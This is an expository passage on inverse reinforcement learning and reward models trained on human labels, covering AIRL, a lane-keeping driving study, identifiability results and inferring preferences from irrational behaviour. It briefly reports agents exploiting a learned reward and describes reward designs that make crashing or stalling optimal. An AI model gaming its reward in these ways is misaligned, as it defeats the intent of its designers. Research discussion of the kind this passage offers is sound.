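In a drive of two moves on the four-lane road, starting in lane 1 with all weights at zero, the nine possible action sequences are equally likely, and the expected counts are about $(2.22, 0.67, 0.11, 0)$. The expert visits lanes 1, 2 and 3 once each, so the gradient is about $(-1.22, 0.33, 0.89, 0)$. Its signs are the same as in Abbeel and Ng's first weight vector. The algorithm lowers the weight of lane 1, raises those of lanes 2 and 3, and recomputes the expected counts. When the gradient reaches zero, the counts match, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies here too. In environments without randomness, the optimisation problem is convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a suboptimal solution.

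A real road network has too many paths to list, because the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues therefore work backwards from the destination to get the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to get the expected number of visits to each road.

They applied the method to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described a route by its road types, speeds, numbers of lanes and turns. After discarding trips that were too short, too noisy or too circular, they trained on 20% of the rest and tested on the other 7,403 trips. For each test trip, the model predicted the route from the start and destination.

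| Model | Average share of the route predicted | Trips with at least 90% predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Turn-by-turn probabilities, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The turn-by-turn model assigns probabilities to each choice separately, so it can give equally good routes different probabilities. If two of three equally good routes begin with the same turn, it gives those two 25% each and the third 50%, whereas the maximum entropy model gives each route a third.

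Ziebart and colleagues found the maximum entropy model significantly better than the others, but it beat the turn-by-turn model by only about one percentage point on average. It still got more than a tenth of the route wrong on nearly half of the trips. The experiment tested how well a learned reward predicts what drivers do, which is easier than using it to train a new driver.

When actions have random outcomes, the path formula is only an approximation. Ziebart later developed a version for that case, maximum causal entropy IRL, in which the expert picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its action-value. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular formulation of IRL. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, this model is identical to the dynamic discrete choice models that econometricians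 have used since the 1980s. In those models, choices appear random because the researcher can't observe private influences on each decision.

### A reward from a classifier

The methods so far work with features that somebody has designed, and they need to know or compute a lot about the environment. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, uses neural networks and learns by trial and error. Its central part is a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a given action in a given state came from the expert rather than from the agent:

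$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent's current policy takes the action, and $f$ is a neural network. In each round, the agent collects new trajectories, the discriminator trains on these and the expert's, and the agent updates its policy to maximise the reward

$$\log D(s,a) - \log(1 - D(s,a)) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

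Suppose $e^f = 0.6$ for some action and the agent takes it 20% of the time. The discriminator's output is $0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75$, and the reward is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, so the agent learns to take the action more often. If its probability reaches 60%, the output drops to 0.5 and the reward to zero. At the end of successful training, the agent behaves like the expert and the output is 0.5 everywhere.

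At that point, $f$ contains only the advantage of each action, which is its action-value minus the value of the state, like the shaped rewards for the four-lane road. Such a reward works well until the environment changes. Suppose the steering is reversed, so that turning the wheel right moves the car left. In lane 1, the old reward for steering right is still 0, the highest available, so the car can steer right forever, stay in lane 1 and collect the best possible total. A reward of +1 for being in lane 3 would still get the car to lane 3.

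Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s).$$

The last two terms are potential-based shaping, with $h$ as the potential. They capture which actions lead where, and the reward kept for later use is $g$, which depends only on the state. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant, under fairly strong conditions. The true reward must depend only on the state, actions must have predictable outcomes, and all the states must be linked through shared predecessors, as they are on the four-lane road. Training must also reach its optimum, which isn't guaranteed in practice.

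To test the idea, they trained a simulated four-legged robot to run forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy from GAIL, a related method that imitates the expert without recovering a reward, had been close to optimal on the intact robot. On the disabled one, it scored −58.8 and failed to move forward. An agent trained afresh on AIRL's state-only reward learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs, and scored 130.3. An agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5, more than twice as much. This is good evidence that a learned reward can still be useful after a change that makes a copied policy fail. However, the demonstrations came from a trained agent, and were probably more consistent than a person's would be.

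Restricting the reward to states lowers AIRL's performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward that could depend on actions and 891.9 with a state-only one. AIRL did about as well as GAIL when the environment didn't change, so its advantage lies in settings where someone intends to reuse the reward.

### Planning, models and experts

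IRL usually requires much more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning, because learning to act is one step in a larger loop. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round. Ziebart and colleagues' algorithm recomputes the expected visits whenever the weights change, and to save time they considered only a fixed set of reasonably good routes. AIRL needs only a partial policy update per round, but each round requires new trajectories. With a real car, collecting them in the early rounds would mean driving on the road with a poor policy.

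Many methods also need a model of the environment. Ng and Russell's condition includes the transition probabilities, and Ziebart and colleagues had a complete map of Pittsburgh's roads. Road maps are easy to get, but nobody has a comparable model of how patients respond to treatment, and an algorithm can't experiment on patients to build one.

Recent work has eased both problems, though not yet with a single method that suits every task. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the repeated training. In the maximum entropy model, every reward that explains the expert's policy has the form

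$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + \nu(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nu(s')\right],$$

which is the logarithm of the policy plus a potential-based shaping term. Finding such a reward is a matter of solving linear equations. Shehab and colleagues use this for rewards that change over time, and their algorithm finds the explanation with the fewest changes in polynomial time, meaning that the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. However, it still needs the transition probabilities, and the demonstrations in the paper are small grid worlds.

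Kang describes a 2025 method that learns from a fixed log of states, actions and next states, with no further access to the environment. It trains an action-value network to make the expert's recorded choices likely and to satisfy the Bellman equation, which relates the values to the reward. The obvious measure of error in that equation squares the error from a single random next state, which is biased because it also counts the environment's randomness as error. The method corrects for this and trains by ordinary gradient steps. Kang is one of its inventors and presents it as the remedy for the problems of earlier approaches, so independent comparisons would be welcome. Still, it fits the medical example much better than AIRL does, since hospitals have records of past treatments and can't let an agent try out new ones.

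*Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* accepts demonstrations that are only better than small variations on themselves, and the maximum entropy model tolerates occasional mistakes, but both still need an expert who can do the task. The Gradient gives the example of a simulated body with many joints. Almost nobody could work out the controls that make it run, but anyone can see whether it is running properly. VICE, a later relative of AIRL, therefore learns from examples of successful outcomes instead of complete demonstrations.

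## Training a reward model on labelled states

Many physical tasks are easier to judge than to perform or describe. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to knock one block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. The whip's motion is so hard to predict that writing a formula for a good swing would be impractical, but anyone can see afterwards whether the block is out and the tower is still standing.

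Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) point out in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that judging an outcome is also often easier than writing a program to judge it. The program needs some way to measure the outcome, and they list earlier robotics projects that used thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects and accelerometers to tell how far a door had opened. A new task may need new equipment. Demonstrations avoid the need for this equipment, but somebody has to guide the robot's arm by hand or steer it remotely, which most people find awkward, whereas a person can label a state just by looking at it.

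A robot passes through tens or hundreds of thousands of states in a single training run, too many for a person to label. The person labels a small share of them, and a model trained on those labels predicts the reward for the rest.

### Collecting, labelling, fitting and freezing

The designer first collects states, usually as camera frames, and a person labels each one as good or bad. The designer then uses supervised learning to train a model to predict the labels. In the basic recipe, the designer next freezes the model's parameters and runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with the model's output as the reward. The algorithm needs no modification because the learned reward replaces a hand-written one.

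The choice of states matters as much as the labels. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), a paper on a related method that learns rewards from behaviour, recommends covering the states that the agent will visit later, because the model learns to be accurate on the kind of states in its training set. The same advice applies here, but it is hard to follow in advance because nobody knows exactly where an untrained agent will go. Designers therefore include plenty of failures. Luo and colleagues typically steer the robot themselves to collect about 200 frames of success and 1,000 of failure, and add more examples if the classifier makes mistakes.

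One judgement can label many frames. For *WoVR+* (2026), a system that trains robots inside a learned simulation, annotators mark the moment an attempt first succeeds. Every frame from then on counts as a success, and all other frames count as failures, including those of attempts that never succeed. This works well for a task such as packing a phone, where success lasts once achieved, but it would mislabel frames in lane-keeping, where a car can leave the correct lane a second after entering it.

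### What the fitted number means

Suppose a group of frames look the same to the model, and the person has labelled a share $p$ of them +1 and the rest −1. If the model outputs $r$ for all of them, its average squared error is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)(-1-r)^2 = \left(r-(2p-1)\right)^2 + 1-(2p-1)^2.$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $r$, and it is zero when $r = 2p-1$. A model trained with squared error should therefore output 0.6 for frames that the person calls good 80% of the time, and 0 for frames that the person calls good half the time.

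Cross-entropy, the other common loss, uses labels of 1 and 0 and a model that outputs a probability $q$. The average loss is

$$-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = p$, so the output for the same frames should be 0.8. Some losses don't give a probability at all. ETH Zurich's *Population minimizers of different loss functions* lists the hinge loss, used in support vector machines, as one that recovers only the more likely label. With that loss, the ideal output is +1 whether 80% or 51% of the labels are good.

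These results assume unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it. Mey and Loog (2019) explain in *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* that a model that can't represent the true probabilities can only approximate them. They also note that under squared error, only outputs from −1 to 1 correspond to probabilities. An unrestricted model may output 1.3, which doesn't correspond to any probability.

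The mix of training frames also affects the reward model's output. *WoVR+* samples frames from the rarer class more often so that neither class dominates. Suppose successes make up 10% of the frames and the training procedure balances the classes evenly. A frame with a 10% chance of being a success then gets an output of 0.5. The output can still be used to tell which of two frames is more likely to be a success, but it is no longer the probability that a person would label the frame a success.

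Even a correct $p$ measures how likely the label is, which can differ from how good the state is. If glare hides the lane markings, a model trained with squared error may output 0 because its input doesn't show which lane the car is in. The agent then receives the same reward as in a state that the person was unsure how to label.

The designer also has to decide how to turn $p$ into a reward. On a task that never ends, $p$ and $2p-1$ have the same optimal policies, because doubling every reward and subtracting 1 doesn't change which policy is best. Singh and colleagues use $\log p$ instead, partly because it often rises smoothly as the agent gets closer to the goal. The four-lane road shows the difference. Suppose a classifier that recognises lane 3 gives these probabilities:

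| Lane | $p$ | $2p-1$ | $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.98 | −4.61 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.30 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.30 |

Moving from lane 1 to lane 2 raises $2p-1$ by only 0.18 but raises $\log p$ by 2.3, so the logarithm gives the car a much clearer signal that it is heading the right way. However, this signal depends on very small probabilities, which are hard to estimate. If the classifier outputs 0.001 for lane 1 instead of 0.01, $p$ hardly changes, but $\log p$ drops by 2.3.

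If the agent can end the task early, the sign of the reward also matters. Since $\log p$ is never positive, ending early can give a higher total than continuing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a car that stays in lane 3 forever gets a total of about −0.51. If it could end the episode by driving into a barrier, it would get −0.05 once and nothing afterwards, so crashing would give the higher total. Rewards that are always positive, such as $p$ itself, can lead the agent to delay finishing. A robot that hovers forever just short of its goal at $p = 0.5$ collects a total of 5, while one that finishes on the next step collects $0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4$.

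Both biases are also known in adversarial imitation learning, where a classifier likewise provides the reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes the always-positive reward as an implicit survival bonus and the logarithmic reward as a penalty on every step. The penalty can be useful when the agent should finish as fast as possible, according to *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021), but it hinders an agent whose task is to stay in good states.

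Robotics researchers often avoid the problem with a threshold. In *PAKT* (2026), a robot doing assembly work gets a reward of 1 if the classifier's probability of success is above 0.85 and 0 otherwise. If the episode ends at the first success, an agent that discounts future rewards does best by succeeding as soon as possible. But a robot that hasn't yet succeeded learns nothing from this kind of reward, so Luo and colleagues, who also use it, add 20 to 30 demonstrations and human corrections during training.

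### A driving agent trained on labels

Hilleli and El-Yaniv ran their reward induction experiment on a commercial game, *Assetto Corsa*. They could not read the game's internal data or speed up its clock, so the agent had to learn in real time, at about ten frames per second, with a delay of 70 milliseconds between each image and the resulting key press. The agent controlled only the steering, by pressing left, right or neither. A simple controller held the speed at 50 km/h, and there were no other vehicles on the road.

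Hilleli and El-Yaniv first trained a neural network to imitate a human driver. The driver spent about two hours on three tracks, trying to avoid accidents but ignoring the lane markings, which only one track had. This produced about 70,000 frames, each recorded with the key the driver was pressing, and the network learned to predict the key from the images. They wanted this network only as a starting point. It could drive well enough to avoid the worst damage, and its early layers had learned to pick out relevant parts of the image.

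They then changed the task to keeping to the second lane from the right. They built a reward network with the same layers as the imitation network, except the last, and initialised it with that network's parameters. The new last layer had a single output between −1 and 1, which avoided the problem of outputs outside that range. They trained the network with squared error on about 30,000 new frames from roughly an hour of driving, labelled +1 in the correct lane and −1 elsewhere. Hilleli and El-Yaniv (2018) explain in the peer-reviewed version of the study, *Toward Deep Reinforcement Learning without a Simulator*, that the instructor labelled frames in real time while the agent drove, and that two labels were easier to give at that pace than a graded score.

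The network's 97% accuracy on held-out frames may somewhat overstate how well it generalises. Frames recorded a tenth of a second apart look almost identical, so if the held-out frames were chosen at random, most of them closely matched a frame in the training set. Holding out a whole stretch of road would have been a harder test.

For the last stage, Hilleli and El-Yaniv used double deep Q-learning, a variant of the Q-learning procedure in which a neural network estimates the action-values. Ordinary Q-learning takes the highest estimated value in the next state, and when the estimates contain random errors, the highest one is often too high. The double version uses the current network to choose the action and an older copy of the network to value it:

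$$r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{old}}\!\left(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right).$$

The reward $r$ was the frozen reward network's output for the current frame. The Q-network's parameters came from the imitation network, except for those in the last layer, which had to produce values instead of action probabilities. To prepare the last layer, the imitation policy first drove while only the Q-network's last two layers learned. The whole network then trained on the 5,000 most recent frames, about eight minutes of driving, and the agent took a random action 5% of the time. Training lasted 3.5 million frames, about four days of driving.

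The discount factor was 0.9 per frame, so at ten frames per second a reward five seconds ahead counts about half a percent as much as an immediate one. With such steep discounting, an agent would learn little from a reward at the end of a lap. The agent could learn to keep its lane because the reward model trained on the labelled frames gave a reward for every moment of the drive.

The agent learned to drive in the designated lane. This is the study's most convincing result, because none of the two hours of demonstrations had shown that behaviour. The imitation policy earned an average reward of −0.45 from the reward network. If the network's outputs were nearly always close to +1 or −1, the policy spent about 27% of its time in the correct lane, roughly what one would expect of a driver who ignores which of four lanes it is in. The trained agent scored higher. The 2016 paper presents this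 as outperforming the instructor's demonstration, but in the later version Hilleli and El-Yaniv concede that the comparison is not exactly "apples to apples", since the demonstrations had never aimed at a particular lane. The improvement shows that the labels changed what the agent tried to do, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent drove better than a person trying to do the same thing.

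### Labels as a safety measure

A driving agent will crash as it explores, so Hilleli and El-Yaniv used a second set of labels to reduce accidents. The instructor alternated between ordinary driving and deliberately poor driving along or over the edge of the road. Frames in which the car was on the road and facing the right way were labelled +1, and all others −1. They trained a safety network on these labels in the same way as the reward network. Whenever its output fell below a threshold during reinforcement learning, the imitation policy took over the steering until the car was out of danger.

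The table shows the average number of accidents per epoch at successive stages of training. An epoch is 15,000 frames, or about 25 minutes of driving.

| Agent | Epochs 0–3 | Epochs 3–12 | Epochs 12–39 | Epochs 39–120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting parameters | 116.6 | 104.7 | 68.5 | 41 |
| Imitation start | 67 | 65.3 | 68.1 | 44.5 |
| Imitation start and safety network | 47 | 46.1 | 36.1 | 23.3 |

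Starting from the imitation network prevented many early accidents, but this advantage had disappeared by epochs 12 to 39, while the safety network kept preventing accidents. Over the 120 epochs, the figures add up to about 6,460 accidents for the random start, 6,230 for the imitation start and 3,420 with the safety network. Hilleli and El-Yaniv also report faster learning with the safety network, perhaps because the car spent less time in places a good driver would never reach.

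The last row describes the agent and the safe policy together, so it doesn't show how well the agent would have driven alone at that stage. But the safe policy stepped in less often as training went on, and in the final epochs both agents that started with imitation could complete tracks without an accident. Nobody could train a real car this way, but Hilleli and El-Yaniv suggest that a physical car's safe policy might stop the car and hand control to a human driver.

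They also mention an alternative that needs only one network, trained with ordinary labels for lane position and extremely low ones for unsafe states. The reward itself would then penalise unsafe states, but the agent could learn to avoid the edge only after reaching it. The separate safety network takes control before the agent gets there, which is more useful while the agent is still learning.

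### Training with a fifth of the labels

To test how much reward quality matters, Hilleli and El-Yaniv trained another reward network on only 20% of the labelled frames. Its held-out accuracy was 66%, which may be hardly better than guessing, because a network that always output "bad" would have done equally well if the car was outside the correct lane in two thirds of the held-out frames. They then trained one agent on this network's output and another on the original network's, and scored both agents with the original network. The agent trained on the new network's output scored lower, which they take as evidence that a reward network must generalise correctly to states the instructor never labelled.

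A reward with many errors need not lead to bad driving. If a network outputs +1 or −1 and is wrong on a random 34% of frames, whatever the car is doing, the average reward is $0.66 - 0.34 = 0.32$ in the correct lane and −0.32 in any other. These are the original rewards multiplied by 0.32, so the optimal policies stay the same, although the agent would probably need longer to find them. A real network's errors, however, are systematic. If it mistakes lane 2 for lane 3 on a shaded bend, it will make the same mistake on every lap, and the agent will learn to take that bend in lane 2. A designer should therefore check where a reward model makes errors as well as how often.

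The test compares only two amounts of data, so it doesn't show how many labels would have been enough. It also favours the agent that trained on the original network's output, because that network scored both agents. The accuracies, 97% and 66%, are so far apart that this bias probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

Later evidence also supports the general conclusion that a more accurate judge produces a better agent. *RoboReward* (2026) compares several sources of reward for a real robot arm, including a person who judged each attempt and two AI models that judged it from images. With the person's rewards, the robot's success rates on two tasks rose by 70 and 80 percentage points, to 75% and 90%. The AI model that produced better results was also more accurate on a separate benchmark, and it closed much of the gap between the other model's results and the person's. The robot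 received a reward only at the end of each attempt, so the experiment doesn't replicate the lane-keeping test.

### The reward network as its own examiner

The main weakness of the driving study is that Hilleli and El-Yaniv used the same reward network to train the agent and to evaluate it. They had no natural measure of driving skill and no access to the car's true position, so they measured performance by average reward. They state that this works if the reward network reliably reflects good driving. But the agent had spent four days learning to increase that same reward. If the network had misclassified part of the hard shoulder as the correct lane, an agent that drove there would still have scored very well.

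The 97% accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the trained agent may have visited places that the labelled frames didn't cover. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found that some of their agents exploited a learned reward. The 2016 paper suggests repeating the labelling and reinforcement learning stages several times, which would let the instructor correct such mistakes, but the reported experiment used a single round.

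The 2018 version also measures accidents, using sudden changes in the speed shown on the screen to detect them. This measure doesn't depend on the reward network, so the safety results are more reliable than the lane-keeping score. However, it can't confirm that the car was in the correct lane, since a car on an empty road is no more likely to crash in lane 2 than in lane 3.

The instructor could have estimated how reliably the trained agent kept to the lane by watching it drive and labelling only 500 more frames, spaced far enough apart to be nearly independent. If the car had been in the correct lane in 95% of them, the estimate would have been accurate to within about two percentage points. The study shows that an agent can learn to earn high reward from a network trained on an hour of labels, and that its behaviour changes in the intended direction. Without the extra check, however, it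 remains uncertain how reliably the agent kept to the lane.

### The missing comparisons

The study compares versions of its own method, but it doesn't compare labels with a written reward or with IRL. Hilleli and El-Yaniv say that without the game's internal data, a reward based on the car's position would have required explicit image processing. That is true, but it isn't a strong reason to leave out the comparison, because they also say that simple image processing can easily extract road boundaries, and their experiment already used such processing to read the car's speed and detect when it was facing the wrong way. A rough written reward based on the track's lane markings might have worked badly on bends or in shadow, but the comparison would then have shown how much the labels helped.

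The existing demonstrations were unusable for IRL because the driver had ignored the lanes. A fair test would have required a new recording of someone driving in the correct lane, and an hour of it would have taken about as long to produce as the hour of labelled driving. The same recording would have allowed an even simpler comparison, with an agent that just copied the driver.

Time may have been one reason for the omission. A full training run took four days, and an IRL method that alternates between learning a reward and learning to drive would have needed at least one such run. Whatever the reason, the results don't show that labels were the best way to teach this task.

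### From the game to real robots

In 2018, Hilleli and El-Yaniv said that whether their approach could train real robots without a realistic simulator was a major open question. A year later, Singh and colleagues taught a robot to push mugs onto a coaster, drape cloth over an object and put books on a shelf, with one to four hours of practice and rewards from a classifier trained on images. As the robot learned, it queried a person for new labels, which were used to update the classifier.

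Luo and colleagues show more clearly what a trained classifier can do when someone measures the result independently. Their classifiers generally exceed 95% accuracy, similar to the driving network, but the researchers define success in physical terms. A memory card, for example, must be fully inserted in its slot. After an hour and a half of training, the robot inserted the card in 100% of test attempts, compared with 29% for an agent that imitated the same amount of human data. When the researchers chained the steps for assembling a computer motherboard, the finished computer started up.

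These results can't be credited to the labels alone. The labels let the robot detect when it had succeeded, but a person also helped it succeed by demonstrating the tasks and correcting it during training. On tasks that involve grasping, Luo and colleagues also added a small hand-written penalty to stop the robot from opening and closing its gripper unnecessarily.

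## What demonstrations and labels each reveal about the reward

Researchers call a reward function identifiable from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. A perfect expert's actions do not identify the reward, however many are recorded. On the four-lane road, they fit a reward of zero everywhere as well as they fit the original. An expert who makes occasional mistakes reveals more, because such an expert makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward.

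### What a noisy expert's choices determine

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much more. Their expert chooses as in maximum causal entropy IRL, taking action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how random the choices are and $V(s)$, the value of the state, makes the probabilities add up to 1. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the expert always takes the best action. The observer knows $\lambda$, the discount factor and the transition probabilities, and has watched for long enough to know every choice probability.

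Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and a driver in lane 2 steers right about 7.4 times as often as they stay. Since $7.4 \approx e^2$, steering right must have an action-value 2 higher than staying. Such comparisons work only between actions in the same lane. There are four lanes with three actions each, so the reward function has twelve values to determine. Each lane gives two differences, or eight in total, which leaves four free numbers. Cao and colleagues show that these are the values of the four lanes, and that for any choice of those values, exactly one reward function fits both them and the driver's behaviour.

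The proof that nothing else is free takes a few lines. Keep $\lambda = 1$ and suppose that two reward functions, $r_1$ and $r_2$, lead to the same behaviour. Then $Q_1 - V_1 = Q_2 - V_2$ for every action, so within a state the action-values all differ by the same amount, $\Phi(s) = V_1(s) - V_2(s)$. Since $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$,

$$r_1(s,a) - r_2(s,a) = \Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(s')\right],$$

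which is a potential-based shaping term with $-\Phi$ as the potential. Kang proves the other direction: adding such a term raises every action-value in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, which leaves the probabilities as they were. Behaviour therefore fixes the reward up to a potential-based term and no further. Kang credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of how people choose.

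This ambiguity does little harm as long as the environment stays the same, because all the rewards that fit lead to the same driving. But people often want a reward so they can predict behaviour after the environment changes. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that when government policy changes, so does the way people decide, and a model fitted to their past decisions may no longer hold.

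### Reversing the steering

Suppose the change on the four-lane road is the reversed steering from the AIRL example. Before the fault, an IRL algorithm had returned the road's shaped rewards as a table with one number for each lane and command. The best command in each lane earns 0. An agent that retrains on this table after the fault can still earn 0 at every step by giving the same commands as before, and no other behaviour earns as much.

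| Starting lane | Best command in the table | Where the car goes with reversed steering | Total under the original reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Stays in lane 1 | −10 |
| 2 | Right | To lane 1, and stays there | −10 |
| 3 | Stay | Stays in lane 3 | 10 |
| 4 | Left | Stays in lane 4 | −10 |

Cars that start in lanes 1 and 2 end up against the left edge of the road, and a car that starts in lane 4 stays at the right edge. With the original reward, the agent would learn to swap its commands and drive to lane 3.

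This doesn't contradict the shaping theorem. If the agent calculated its bonus from the lane it actually entered, the bonus would stay harmless under any steering. But the table lists rewards with the bonus each command earned under the old steering already added, so nobody can separate the two by looking at the numbers.

### What extra assumptions and extra experts add

One remedy, which AIRL uses, is to assume that the reward depends only on the state. According to Kang, a noisy expert then reveals the reward up to a constant, provided that the only potential-based terms that are the same for every action are constants. The four-lane road meets this condition. From lane 2 the car can reach lanes 1, 2 and 3, so a term that is the same for every action must give those lanes the same potential. From lane 3 the car can reach lanes 2, 3 and 4, so lane 4 must have that potential too. The expert's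 behaviour therefore determines the reward except for a number added to every reward, which changes no decision on a road without an end.

The condition fails when two roads have no junction between them. A driver's behaviour on each road shows which lane they prefer there, but not which road they prefer. The condition can also fail when actions have random outcomes, because two actions can lead to different mixtures of states with the same average potential. The assumption that reward depends only on the state may also be wrong. If a driver dislikes turning the wheel, an algorithm that allows only state-based rewards can account for this only through the rewards it assigns to the lanes.

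Econometricians usually assume instead that they know the reward of one action in every state. In Kang's example, a model of when to replace a bus engine, the analyst supplies the cost of a new engine. Magnac and Thesmar proved that knowing the rewards of one action determines all the others. This assumption doesn't help with lane-keeping, because anyone who knew the reward for staying in each lane would already know the whole reward function. Errors in the assumed rewards are also hard to notice, because the resulting reward function still explains the expert's behaviour perfectly and may fail only when the environment changes.

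Observing experts in several environments replaces some of these assumptions with data. Each expert's behaviour gives the reward in terms of one unknown value per state. If two experts share a reward, the two expressions must be equal, which produces a set of linear equations. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank $2|\mathcal{S}| - 1$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states. The four-lane road has eight unknown values and twelve equations, of which seven must be independent. Two drivers are enough if one has ordinary steering and the other has reversed steering, or if they have the same car but different discount factors. In practice, recording one driver in two cars would be easier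 than finding two drivers with exactly the same reward and known discount factors.

If the transition probabilities are estimates, tiny errors can change the rank and so the test's result. More seriously, Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the expert's actions. A recording may show that drivers slow down in the rain, but it can't show how much they dislike rain itself, because a penalty for every rainy minute lowers the total reward of every policy equally. This doesn't matter until an agent can choose which day to travel. Rolland and colleagues therefore also ask whether a reward that fits two experts would train an optimal agent in one particular new environment, which can be true even when the reward isn't identifiable.

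Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features also helps, because fewer rewards can then fit the data. Rolland and colleagues give a similar test for this case, which is easier to pass with fewer features. If no weighting of the features gives the same nonzero reward everywhere, passing the test also determines the additive constant. However, this approach assumes that the true reward is such a sum. If the driver cares about something that none of the features measures, the algorithm can only fit the resulting behaviour using the features it has.

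### Goals or bad planning

All these results assume that the observer knows how the expert turns goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and lapses. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

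A driver who heads for lane 3 and stays there may be a good planner who wants to be in lane 3. The same driver may hate lane 3 but plan so badly that they always choose the worst action for themselves. They may want nothing and drive this way from habit, or they may get a reward for each key press and never think ahead. All four explanations predict the same driving. Any reward function fits any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns that policy. Unlike the potential-based ambiguity, this one may remain even if the observer watches the person in more environments.

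Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation would not reliably identify a person's true reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy and takes only a short extra instruction, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The habit explanation is close to that minimum because it consists of the policy and a reward of zero. They also argue that a realistic account of a person, with their particular wishes and biases, is longer. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so an explanation in which the driver hates lane 3 is about as simple as one in which the driver likes it.

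Program lengths depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their claims hold only for languages that are in some sense reasonable. But the practical consequence doesn't depend on simplicity. If an agent knows nothing about a person's planner, then for any policy it chooses, some reward that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest possible.

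IRL researchers usually respond by assuming a planner, such as one that chooses better actions exponentially more often. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that some assumption is necessary, and point out that people often agree about when someone else is irrational. But the assumption has to be roughly right. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites a later proof by Skalse and Abate that a wrong model of the planner almost always leads to a wrong reward. The exponential model, for example, yields the right optimal policies only for people who choose the best action more often than any other. Hong and colleagues found that when actions are continuous, even a tiny error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward.

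Armstrong and Mindermann say that IRL can still work well on clearly specified problems. A sober driver on a familiar road is probably trying to stay in the lane. Their argument matters more for decisions people are known to make badly, such as how much to save or whether to gamble, where a mistake can easily look like a preference.

### Learning what behaviour means from examples

Another response is to learn the link between goals and behaviour from cases where the goal is known. Shah and colleagues did this in 2019 by training a model of the planner on a set of known reward functions, each paired with a known policy. *Supervised Reward Inference* instead learns to predict reward directly from behaviour. Its method needs a collection of training tasks, each with recordings of behaviour and a sample of states labelled with their correct rewards. One neural network condenses the recordings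 into a summary of the task, and another uses that summary to predict the reward of a given state. For a new task, the method needs only recordings, which don't have to show attempts at the task. For example, a person can point at a cup, as long as the training tasks included examples of pointing along with the rewards it indicated.

The paper proves that with enough data, the predicted reward approaches the average of all the rewards that could explain the behaviour, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that optimises this average gets the highest expected return possible with that information. The proof assumes that people behave in the new task as they did in the training tasks, that the labelled states cover every part of the environment and that the networks can represent the correct answer. It also assumes a continuous reward, although the method worked in experiments where the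 reward jumps by 5 points when the robot succeeds.

The experiments used a simulated robot arm. On one set of tasks, the arm had to pick up an object and carry it to a goal, and the only clue to the goal was a hand reaching towards it. The score was 0 if the object stayed as far from the goal as it started and 1 if it was at the goal throughout. Agents trained on the inferred reward scored 0.822 on average, compared with 0.903 for agents trained on the true reward. AIRL, GAIL and direct imitation all scored about zero.

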